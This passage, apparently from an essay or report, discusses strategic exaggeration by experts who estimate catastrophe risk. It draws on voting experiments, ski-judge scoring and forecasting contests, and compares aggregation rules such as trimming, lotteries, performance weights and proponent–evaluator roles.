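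The clearest sign of exaggeration would be experts changing their estimates when only the rule for combining them changes. If a panel's highest estimates rise once its members learn that the decision will be based on the highest one, new evidence about the catastrophe cannot explain the rise. A gap between what experts say in confidence and what they tell the decision-maker would also be informative. A link between experts' estimates and the policies they favor would be informative only among experts with the same information. Honest panels show such a link too, because someone who sincerely believes that a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening will usually want precautions.

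A wide range does not by itself prove that experts exaggerated. In the earlier example, a hundred honest experts typically produced a range from 0.02% to 30%. Basili lists strategic manipulation as one of several problems with structured methods of consulting experts, along with polarization, overconfidence, self-censorship and pressure to conform. Overconfidence and polarization can widen a range even when no one lies, and pressure to conform can narrow a range that should be wide.

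### Mean and median voting in the laboratory

*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups chose the quantity of a public good by averaging their members' votes. The researchers assigned each participant an ideal quantity and paid more the closer the group's decision came to it, so they could see whether participants voted honestly. Theoretical models disagreed about how much people would exaggerate. The results fell between what honest voting and fully strategic voting would have produced.

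Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, found stronger exaggeration among 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each member lost a point for every unit between the group's number and their own ideal number. Members knew each other's ideals and could watch the votes change for about 20 seconds before voting closed. Each student played up to 80 rounds under one of three rules: the mean, the median, or a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest votes.

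Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at the ends of the scale. The table shows the average distance of the group's number from the theoretical prediction for strategic voters and from the result of honest voting.

| Rule | Distance from strategic prediction | Distance from honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Median | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Trimming did little to discourage exaggeration. That fits the theory, because a top vote that the rule discards still keeps the second-highest vote in the average. If every expert on the low panel wants the decision weight to equal their own credence, Louis and colleagues' theorem implies that strategic voting produces a trimmed mean of 3%, twice the 1.5% that honest voting produces.

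In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 students in groups of five divide 100 units among three projects. When the mean of the votes set the division, only 6% of votes were honest. Among participants who did not know each other's preferred divisions, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, so they quickly learned to exaggerate. Honest votes were even rarer when participants knew the others' preferences, which supports Dietrich and List's point about information.

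The results for the median are less reassuring than the theory. With three projects, the medians may not add up to the budget, so the researchers scaled them to fit. Honesty was then part of the most obvious equilibrium for 18 of the 20 roles participants could play, yet only 19% of votes were honest. Most of the dishonest votes were harmless. About 60% of all votes, honest or not, would have served the voter as well as any alternative if everyone else had been honest. Participants whose votes could not change the result had no reason to prefer honesty or lying, and some participants said they had tried to irritate the others.

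If a decision-maker says the median will guide the decision but later looks at the range, the experts who gave its highest and lowest estimates will have had little reason to report accurately.

Students in the other two roles could have gained by voting dishonestly, but none of them found the vote that would have worked. For example, a participant in one role wanted the three projects to receive 20, 20 and 60 units, and could get exactly that by voting for 35, 35 and 30 if the rest of the group voted honestly. Exaggerating under a mean takes no such calculation, and neither does reporting a high number under maxmin.

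### A campus vote and a panel of ski judges

Two years after that experiment, the same researchers held a real vote at the same university, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and found much less strategic voting. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, invited 510 students to decide how to divide donations between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Each group of 17 had 100 euros to allocate. Half of the groups used the mean of the votes, and the rest used the median. In all, 140 students voted.

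Strategic exaggeration should have made students' votes more extreme under the mean than under the median, but neither the distribution nor the variance of votes differed significantly between the two rules. The most common vote overall was to give the workshop everything, which might have looked like exaggeration if the researchers had tested only the mean. When asked afterwards, five of the 74 students who voted under the mean and six of the 66 who voted under the median admitted to an untruthful vote. Four of the five under the mean had cast a vote that was best, or nearly best, given how they expected the others to vote.

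Some students may have concealed a lie, and probably few cared much about the garden. But the contrast with the laboratory results suggests that they may overstate how readily experts would lie. A participant who votes for zero after a computer assigns an ideal of 20 is playing a game well, whereas an expert who believes 10% and reports 30% is misleading somebody about the world. The laboratory participants also had many rounds to learn, while the campus vote took place once.

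Ski judges are closer to a panel of experts, because they are professionals who give opinions in public. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from top competitions in freeski halfpipe, in which athletes perform tricks as they ski down a channel of snow. Judges score each run from 0 to 100, and sometimes a judge comes from the same country as the athlete. The researchers could compare that judge's score with those of colleagues who had watched the same run and so had nearly the same information.

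Before the 2018/19 season, the result was the average of five scores. Under this system, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did, after adjusting for how generous each judge usually was. From that season on, panels had six or occasionally seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The bias fell to 0.125 points, which is not significantly different from zero.

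This looks like the evidence described above, in which reports change with the rule. If judges had simply liked their compatriots' style, a new way of averaging should have made no difference. But the fall of 0.24 points is not statistically significant in the full data. The fall was large and significant in men's finals, where the bias dropped from 0.635 to 0.105, but the bias hardly changed in women's finals. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the larger panel could account for a reduction of at most 20%, compared with the 66% they observed. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between scores at about the same time. This may have made judges more careful, although the spread of scores for each run did not shrink.

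Even before the change, the bias was small. It raised a compatriot's average by about 0.07 points on a five-judge panel, though a judge could often have added ten points or more. The most likely reason is that judges worry about their reputations, since everyone can see each judge's score and the official results now cross out the scores that the rule discards. The students in Cyprus did not know who else was in their group, so they did not have this worry, and they kept voting at the extremes under the same kind of trimming. An expert on a confidential panel may be closer to the students' position than to the judges'.

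Krumer and colleagues describe their study as the first evidence from real panels of how trimming affects sincere voting. Neither that study nor the voting experiments involved estimates of catastrophe risk. In a direct test, researchers would give specialists the same evidence, then tell a random half that the highest reported estimate will guide the decision and the other half that the median will. They would also ask everyone for a second, confidential estimate to see whether the public and private figures differ. The 2022 persuasion tournament did not compare decision rules, so the specialists' higher estimates cannot show whether they were exaggerating.

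### Contests that reward extreme forecasts

Forecasters with no interest in the decision may still exaggerate if they want to finish first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes it has a 90% chance, and they compete for a single prize. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20% likely. If they instead report more than 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. This problem arises even under a proper scoring rule, because honesty then earns the highest score on average but does not give the best chance of beating someone else.

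In an earlier model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which Witkowski and colleagues summarize, two forecasters each receive a mix of an ordinary score and a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

At least one forecaster has described choosing his forecasts for their likely rank. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. He said afterwards that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. His account does not show how far his forecasts were from his beliefs.

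For rare catastrophes, a contest first pushes reports towards zero. If the low panel competes for one prize and everyone is honest, the expert at 0.1% wins unless the catastrophe happens, in which case the expert at 10% wins. The three in the middle cannot win. The expert who believes the probability is 1% could therefore expect a 99% chance of winning by reporting 0.05%, and the others can reason in the same way. If all five report zero and ties share the prize equally, each has a 20% chance. Even the most worried expert would then do worse by reporting a higher number, which would win only if the catastrophe happened, a 10% chance by that expert's own estimate.

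On a panel of 50, however, a tie at zero gives each expert only a 2% chance of winning. An expert with a credence of 10% would then do better by reporting a higher number, which would win if the catastrophe happened. If a second worried expert did the same, the higher report would win, so both would move towards 100%. A large contest can therefore produce a range from 0% to 100% even among experts who do not care what the decision-maker does.

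Many rewards in forecasting have this form. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave "superforecaster" status to its top 2%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning can be

(1 + own score − average of the others' scores) / n.

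These chances add up to one, and each forecaster's chance rises linearly with their own score, so under a proper scoring rule forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe.

Contest incentives do not always make a panel less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one model, the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Honest forecasters in such a model all rely on the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight. Competition encourages forecasters to rely more on what they alone know. This helps someone who uses the panel's average, but not someone who acts on the highest or lowest report.

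### Warnings from known advocates

If a decision-maker knows that an expert wants precaution, exaggeration may fail. Suppose the adviser is the expert described earlier who has more to lose and favors the precaution at any probability above 2%, while the decision-maker's threshold is still 20%. The decision-maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser's credence is 1%, a 40% chance that it is 10% and a 10% chance that it is 40%. An adviser at 10% or at 40% will give the same warning, because whatever an adviser at 40% might say, one at 10% would copy. After hearing a warning, the decision-maker therefore puts the probability at

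(0.4 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%) / 0.5 = 16%,

and does nothing. The adviser who sincerely believes 40% cannot get the precaution, although an honest report of 40% would justify it if the decision-maker could trust it.

The economist Philippe Colo calls a similar problem "Cassandra's curse", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In his model, an expert who cares only about everyone's welfare advises countries about climate damage. Each country emits too much because others bear most of the harm, so the expert has a reason to overstate the damage. The countries know this, and when there are many of them, they ignore the advice entirely. In a model of climate agreements, Hong and Zhao find that exaggerating the damage can persuade more countries to join, which leaves everyone better off. But once countries anticipate the exaggeration, it could leave them better or worse off overall.

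These theoretical results do not show that climate scientists exaggerate, only that a decision-maker's suspicion can do harm even when the expert is honest. A decision-maker who applies maxmin mechanically avoids this harm by taking the highest report at face value, but an exaggerated report then sways the decision.

### Scientists who understate

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate risks rather than exaggerate them, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They compared past projections with later observations and concluded that scientists had underestimated at least some important effects of warming. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint, objectivity and skepticism, which make an alarming claim riskier for a scientist than a cautious one.

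The odds formula from the discussion of delayed rewards shows how strong this effect could be. An expert who minds a false alarm ten times as much as a missed catastrophe, and whose penalty grows with the square of the error, would report a credence of 10% as 1.1%. The low panel's upper bound would then fall from 10% to 3%, the next-highest report. No expert would have tried to influence the decision, but a decision-maker using maxmin would underestimate how worried the most worried expert was.

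Underestimates in published projections do not prove that scientists reported less than they believed. The scientists may have sincerely expected less damage from warming, or a committee may have left out what its members could not agree on. The underestimates still count against assuming that experts who work on a danger will overstate it. A panel could also include both cautious scientists who understate and a few advocates who exaggerate, and no one could tell from the range alone which estimates to adjust.

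### The Livermore seismic hazard study

One expert can dominate a panel's result without any suggestion of bad faith, as happened in a 1980s study of earthquake hazards at nuclear plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated the hazards at 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It relied heavily on expert judgment because large earthquakes are rare there. One group of experts judged where earthquakes might start and how often, and a second group, of five, judged how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance.

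One of the five ground-motion experts favored a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did, and that expert's input largely determined the mean hazard estimate. A parallel study by the Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, generally found lower mean hazards for the same region, but the two studies' medians were closer.

Suppose four experts' models imply that severe shaking has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and a fifth expert's model implies 20 in 100,000. The mean is 4.8 in 100,000, and the fifth expert contributes 83% of it. The median is still 1 in 100,000. An advocate who wanted stricter building standards could have given the same estimate as the fifth expert by lying, so an unusually high estimate doesn't by itself show that an expert exaggerated.

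Unlike an advocate, the Livermore expert had a model that colleagues could examine and dispute. The argument over the results was about how seismic waves weaken as they travel through eastern North American rock, and it helped persuade the field to adopt formal rules for experts' roles.

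## Ways to keep a range and limit exaggeration

Suppose one member of the low panel reports 40% and the others report between 0.1% and 3%. That member may be an advocate who believes 10%, or an honest expert who alone has found evidence of a real danger. Under maxmin, the decision-maker buys the precaution either way. Boutilier's compensation could make the advocate honest, but the decision-maker would have to know the advocate's stake and observe the outcome. Other remedies are designed to work without that information, but most of those that can withstand many exaggerators also discount the honest expert's report.

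### Dropping the most extreme reports

The simplest remedy is to use the range from the k-th lowest report to the k-th highest. With k = 2, the low panel's range shrinks from 0.1–10% to 0.5–3%. If the expert at 10% reports 100%, the range doesn't change, because the second-highest report is still 3%. If one of the other four experts reports 100%, the upper bound rises only to 10%. In general, k − 1 experts who exaggerate cannot push the upper bound above the highest honest report.

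| k | Range on the low panel | False reports needed to get the precaution under maxmin | Upper bound if the top expert honestly believes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1–10% | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5–3% | 2 | 3% |
| 3 (the median) | 1% | 3 | 1% |

The last column shows the drawback. With k = 2, the decision-maker ignores the honest expert whose estimate is 10%, and would also ignore one who believed 40%. Suppose the true probability is 40% if that second expert is right and 1% otherwise. The precaution is then worth its cost if the expert has at least a 49% chance of being right. For a lone report of 80%, a 24% chance is enough, so anyone who ignores such a report should be at least three-quarters sure that it is wrong.

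The honest expert can still get the precaution by convincing one colleague. If the expert at 3% reads the evidence and moves to 25%, the second-highest report becomes 25%. An advocate would also need a colleague to go along with the exaggeration, so trimming in effect requires a second opinion. Trimming is hardest on experts whose evidence is secret or difficult to explain.

Trimming the lower end of the range stops a single expert from blocking the precaution with a low report, as one can under the unanimity rule. If the expert at 25% on the high panel reports 5%, the second-lowest report is still 30%, so the precaution goes ahead.

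On a large panel, dropping a fixed share of the reports makes more sense than dropping a fixed number. In the earlier model of honest experts centered on 1%, setting k to a fifth of the panel gives a typical upper bound of about 4% with ten experts and 3.5% with a hundred, so the range stops widening as the panel grows. On the panel of a hundred, it would take about 18 exaggerators to lift the upper bound above 20%.

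*The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2023) studies such rules for courts that combine people's views about what range of behavior is acceptable. Each person reports an interval, and the rule takes the p-th lowest of the lower ends and the q-th highest of the upper ends. Miller assumes that each person has a favorite interval and prefers any interval between that favorite and another interval to the other interval. He proves that these are the only strategy-proof rules that treat everyone alike and shift the result by a constant whenever all the intervals shift by that constant. Averaging the ends also treats everyone alike and shifts the result in this way, but it is not strategy-proof.

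Log-odds can shift by any amount, unlike probabilities, which stop at 0% and 100%. When everyone learns from the same evidence, their log-odds all shift by the same amount. A trimmed range therefore shares the hull's advantage that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. After the warning sign that multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the range of 0.5–3% becomes 4.8–23.6%, whether the panel pools or updates first.

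Trimming also limits the damage from an expert who answers "0–100%". If the top expert on the low panel gives that answer, the range with k = 2 is 0.1–3%. But Miller points out that a very wide answer may be valuable information, since it may mean nobody knows much, and trimming removes that information.

### Why a trimmed mean works differently

Organizations more often trim the reports before averaging them, which protects less against exaggeration. Louis and colleagues prove that unless trimming leaves only the median, voters have the same reason to exaggerate as under an ordinary mean. In their example, five people have ideals of 5%, 15%, 25%, 65% and 85%. The first three report 0% and the other two report 100%, so the mean is 40%. Dropping one report from each end leaves two zeros and one 100%, with a mean of 33%, while the median of the five ideals is 25%.

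More trimming thus moves the result away from the middle of the scale and towards the median ideal. Louis and colleagues describe this as a more extreme outcome, which should worry anyone who trims to get a moderate result. For a rare catastrophe, however, a more extreme outcome means a lower probability. In the earlier examples with the low panel, strategic reporting produced a result of 10% with the mean, 3% with the trimmed mean and 1% with the median. A decision-maker who mainly fears inflated probabilities might welcome this.

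*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023) finds that discarding the most extreme reports raises voters' average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. On a risk panel, that person may be the honest expert in the minority who sees the danger.

A trimmed mean gives experts an incentive to polarize because every report that survives trimming affects the result. This incentive does not carry over to the ends of a trimmed range. Each end is a single report, and experts who want that end to equal their own credence cannot gain by misstating it. The incentive returns if the decision-maker combines the two ends. With k = 2, the midpoint on the low panel is 1.75% when everyone is honest. By Yamamura's theorem, it is 3% when everyone reports strategically, and 50% if the two highest members are advocates who want 100%.

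Trimming may also work because experts care about their reputations, as seems to have happened with the ski judges. Krumer and colleagues found that before the change, judges gave male compatriots the panel's highest score 28% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Afterwards, they did so 19% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

An honest outlier who worries about reputation has the same motive to conform. In *Consensus Seeking*, Franaszek and Lewandowski find that a voting rule that excludes the juror who deviates most from the average encourages jurors to move towards it. An expert who believes 40% might then report 5%, and the decision-maker would not learn that somebody was worried. Publishing the excluded reports with their reasons would preserve the warning, although it would give advocates some publicity.

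### Letting chance choose between the bounds

Another possibility is a lottery. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, consider where to put a public facility, such as a library, on a street to minimize the greatest distance any resident has to travel. Each resident reports where they live. The best place is midway between the two outermost residents, but either of them could pull it closer by lying. The proposed mechanism chooses the lowest and highest reports with probability ¼ each, and their midpoint with probability ½. This is the Hurwicz rule with α drawn at random from 0, ½ and 1.

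Suppose the expert at 10% on the low panel wants the result as close to 10% as possible and raises their report by d points. The midpoint moves d/2 points closer to 10%, which reduces the result's average distance from 10% by d/4 because the midpoint has a probability of ½. But the highest report is now d points too high, which increases the average distance by d/4 because that report has a probability of ¼. The two effects cancel, so the expert gains nothing. The members of a group cannot all gain by lying together either. If the lowest and highest experts both report more moderate figures, any gain to one is an equal loss to the other.

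On the low panel, the midpoint is 4.95 points from the most distant expert. The lottery's result is 7.4 points away on average, or 1.5 times as far. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that the lottery's ratio never exceeds 1.5, and that no strategy-proof rule without a lottery can guarantee a ratio below two. Suppose two experts want 0% and 10%, and a rule without a lottery picks 6%. If the second expert wanted 6% instead, a rule with a ratio below two would have to pick a number above 0% and below 6%. That expert could then get 6% by falsely reporting 10%.

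No strategy-proof lottery can guarantee that the greatest distance between the result and an expert's ideal will average less than 1.5 times the smallest possible. If two experts' ideals are 0% and 10%, the result must be on average at least 5 points from one of them. If that is the expert at 10%, the result must still be on average at least 5 points from 10% when that expert reports 20%, or the expert would gain by lying. The lottery must use the same odds when the experts' true ideals are 0% and 20%, because the reports are the same. The best result is then 10%, which is 10 points from each ideal. Every point by which the lottery misses 10% adds a point to the greatest distance, so that distance averages at least 15 points.

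The exact cancellation depends on experts' dissatisfaction growing in proportion to the distance between the result and their own estimate. If it grows with the square of that distance, the expert with the highest estimate would do best to report 13.3% instead of 10%. *Strategy-Proof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions* (2013) proves that no strategy-proof lottery offers a finite guarantee across all cases where dissatisfaction grows faster and faster with distance.

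An advocate can easily exploit the lottery. On the low panel, a report just above 20% gives a one-in-four chance of getting the precaution, and a report above 39.9% gives a three-in-four chance. The lottery treats an honest expert who believes 40% better than trimming does, but a single liar can get the same three-in-four chance.

Public bodies would also find such a lottery hard to defend. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, recalls helping to update an international scheme for matching organs to patients. The organizers required a rule without randomness so that others could audit it. German prosecutors had begun investigating transplant centers in 2012 where doctors had falsified how ill their patients were, and donations fell by around 30% the next year. Walsh notes that checking whether a lottery is fair may take many draws, and a one-off decision provides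 only one draw.

*Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (2020) points out that governments use lotteries for jury service and have used them for military drafts, but it also mentions evidence that a Vietnam-era draft lottery was not entirely random. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) considers lotteries more acceptable when a small group repeatedly chooses where to meet than in major elections. A decision about a catastrophe is more like a major election, because the stakes are high and the lottery may be held only once.

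Walsh proposes replacing the coin with a game. Each expert submits a whole number from 0 to 3 along with their report, and the organizer adds the numbers and divides by 4. The organizer uses the lowest report if the remainder is 0, the midpoint if it is 1 or 2, and the highest report if it is 3. If even one expert picks a number at random and keeps it secret, all four remainders are equally likely whatever the others submit. Anyone can check the arithmetic afterwards. But an advocate who learns the other numbers first can choose the remainder, so the organizer has to collect sealed answers.

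### Weighting experts by performance

None of these rules depends on an expert's skill. In the classical model, developed by Roger Cooke and described in *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field whose answers are known. Two scores determine each expert's weight, as Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The calibration score measures the statistical accuracy of an expert's stated uncertainty, and the information score rewards narrower ranges.

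Performance weights give an honest outlier a better chance than trimming does, because an expert who did well on the test questions keeps their influence even when everyone else disagrees. They also protect against incompetence, but they can give more power to a skilled advocate, who can answer the test questions honestly and exaggerate only about the catastrophe. Suppose the top expert on the low panel earns a weight of 40% and the others get 15% each. That expert can then lift the weighted average above 20% by reporting 48.3%, whereas under equal weights they would have to report 95.4%.

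A hull has no weights, but a decision-maker can admit only experts who pass the test, or limit how much weight any one of them can get. Requiring every expert to have at least a tenth of the weight, as in the earlier example, caps the top expert's weight at 60%. The report needed to get the precaution under maxmin then rises from 20% to 32.6%, so the advocate has to exaggerate more but can still get the precaution without help from other experts.

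### Separating advocates from evaluators

In 1997, after the dispute over the Livermore study, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out a procedure that distinguishes two roles for experts, proponent and evaluator. Proponents argue for a particular model, while evaluators have to consider all the proponents' models, question them, and judge how much support each deserves. Evaluators may favor certain models themselves, but they have to stop arguing for them while they evaluate.

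In the Livermore example, one kind of model gave severe shaking an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, and the other gave it 20 in 100,000. If five evaluators give the second kind between 5% and 20% of the weight, their estimates run from about 2 to 4.8 in 100,000. The decision-maker still has a range, but it now reflects disagreement about the evidence for the models instead of just repeating the proponents' figures.

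Under this procedure, proponents who exaggerate don't move the range unless they persuade evaluators, however many proponents there are. An honest outlier also gets a hearing, which trimming does not provide. The weak point is that a single evaluator can restore an upper bound of 20 in 100,000 by giving all the weight to the second model. A decision-maker could trim the evaluators' estimates with less risk of losing a real warning, because every evaluator has heard the outlier's case. However, the procedure takes time and money, and it works best when experts have explicit models to examine. Enough evaluators may be hard to find in a small field where most specialists have already taken sides in public.

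### Asking experts how confident they are

A decision-maker can ask the experts how firmly they hold their views instead of judging the experts. Nau proposed a method in which each expert has a limited sum to bet and states how much of it they would risk at various probabilities. An expert might risk the whole sum on the probability being between 1% and 30%, but only a fifth of it on the probability being between 5% and 15%. The pooled result weights experts by the size of their sums, so adding another opinion does not automatically widen the range.

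When experts bet on their stated probabilities, those who exaggerate lose money on average. Suppose an expert believes the probability is 10% but bets $500 on the event at odds that would be fair if it were 30%. If someone takes the bet, the expert wins about $1,167 if the event happens and loses $500 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of $333. An advocate may accept that loss to influence the decision, and betting doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to collect. Weighting people by how much they can bet also favors rich advocates.

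Hill (2024), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, proposes a method that requires no bets. Each expert gives a series of ranges that widen as the required confidence rises, and experts compromise by giving up the beliefs they hold least firmly. In one example, a labor market specialist and a real estate specialist on a central bank committee consider raising interest rates. If each is more confident within their own field, the group can follow each specialist in that field, which a single weight per expert does not allow.

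This method is the opposite of trimming. Suppose four experts think the probability is below 5% but are certain only that it is below 50%, while a fifth is certain that it is above 30%. The only range that contradicts nobody's certainties is 30–50%. If the fifth expert has found decisive evidence, the group benefits from it. But an advocate can claim to be certain without penalty, and one such claim is enough to shift the range. Hill assumes that the experts are honest and well-intentioned, and the method depends on that assumption.

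### Leaving the caution to the decision-maker

Some of the pressure to exaggerate comes from a belief that forecasts should err on the side of safety. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues propose scoring forecasts symmetrically and letting policymakers add any caution afterwards. They call this separation a "methodological firewall" between accuracy and advocacy.

The opposing view is that scores should punish missed catastrophes more than false alarms, because missing a catastrophe does more harm. People who expect a catastrophe within a few years may also see little point in protecting forecasters' long-run credibility. And if scientists understate dangers, as Brysse and Oreskes argued, inflated forecasts might lead to better decisions.

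Karger and colleagues predict that the people who consider catastrophe imminent will be the strongest supporters of skewed scoring. Even if that proves true, it would not show that these people were insincere, because anyone who really expected a catastrophe soon would have good reason to worry more about missing it than about false alarms.

The case for the firewall is strongest when the decision-maker uses maxmin. Suppose scores count missed catastrophes ten times as heavily, and every member of the low panel responds by multiplying their odds by ten. The range moves from 0.1–10% to 1.0–52.6%, and the decision-maker buys the precaution although no expert believes the probability is above 10%. With honest estimates, maxmin would base the decision on 10%, more than three times their mean of 2.92%. With the skewed scores, it uses 52.6%, which is 18 times that mean. The decision-maker has applied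 caution twice, through the scores and through maxmin, without choosing the total amount.

If every expert responded as the formula predicts, the decision-maker could recover the honest figures by dividing the reported odds by ten, but then the skewed scoring would have achieved nothing. The decision-maker cannot correct for an advocate's exaggeration, because its size is unknown. Skewed scoring would also make advocates harder to notice, since a report of 50% from someone who believed 10% would look like a normal response to the scoring.

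Double counting matters less under other rules. The median on the low panel would rise from 1% to 9.2%, which is still too low to justify the precaution. Under the unanimity rule with inaction as the status quo, only the lower bound counts, and at 1.0% it does not change the decision.

A decision-maker who wants more caution can instead express it in the costs, which other people can see and dispute. If a catastrophe would really cost 400 units instead of 100, the precaution threshold falls from 20% to 5%. But a lower threshold makes exaggeration easier. With k = 2, the low panel's honest upper bound is 3%, but a single exaggerator can raise it to 10% and trigger the precaution. The median would stay below the threshold, because one false report can raise it only to 3%.

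A firewall also does not stop experts from anticipating how the decision-maker will use their numbers. Maxmin applies caution after the forecasts are made, as Karger and colleagues recommend, but an advocate who knows the rule can still exaggerate in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest checking whether experts have mixed values into their estimates by describing the same policy in two ways. In one version, society already spends $10 billion a year on watching for asteroids, and in the other, the program is only one option among several. The program reduces the risk by the same amount in both, so an expert whose estimates differ is probably favoring or opposing the status quo. The check would not catch an advocate who exaggerates equally in both versions.
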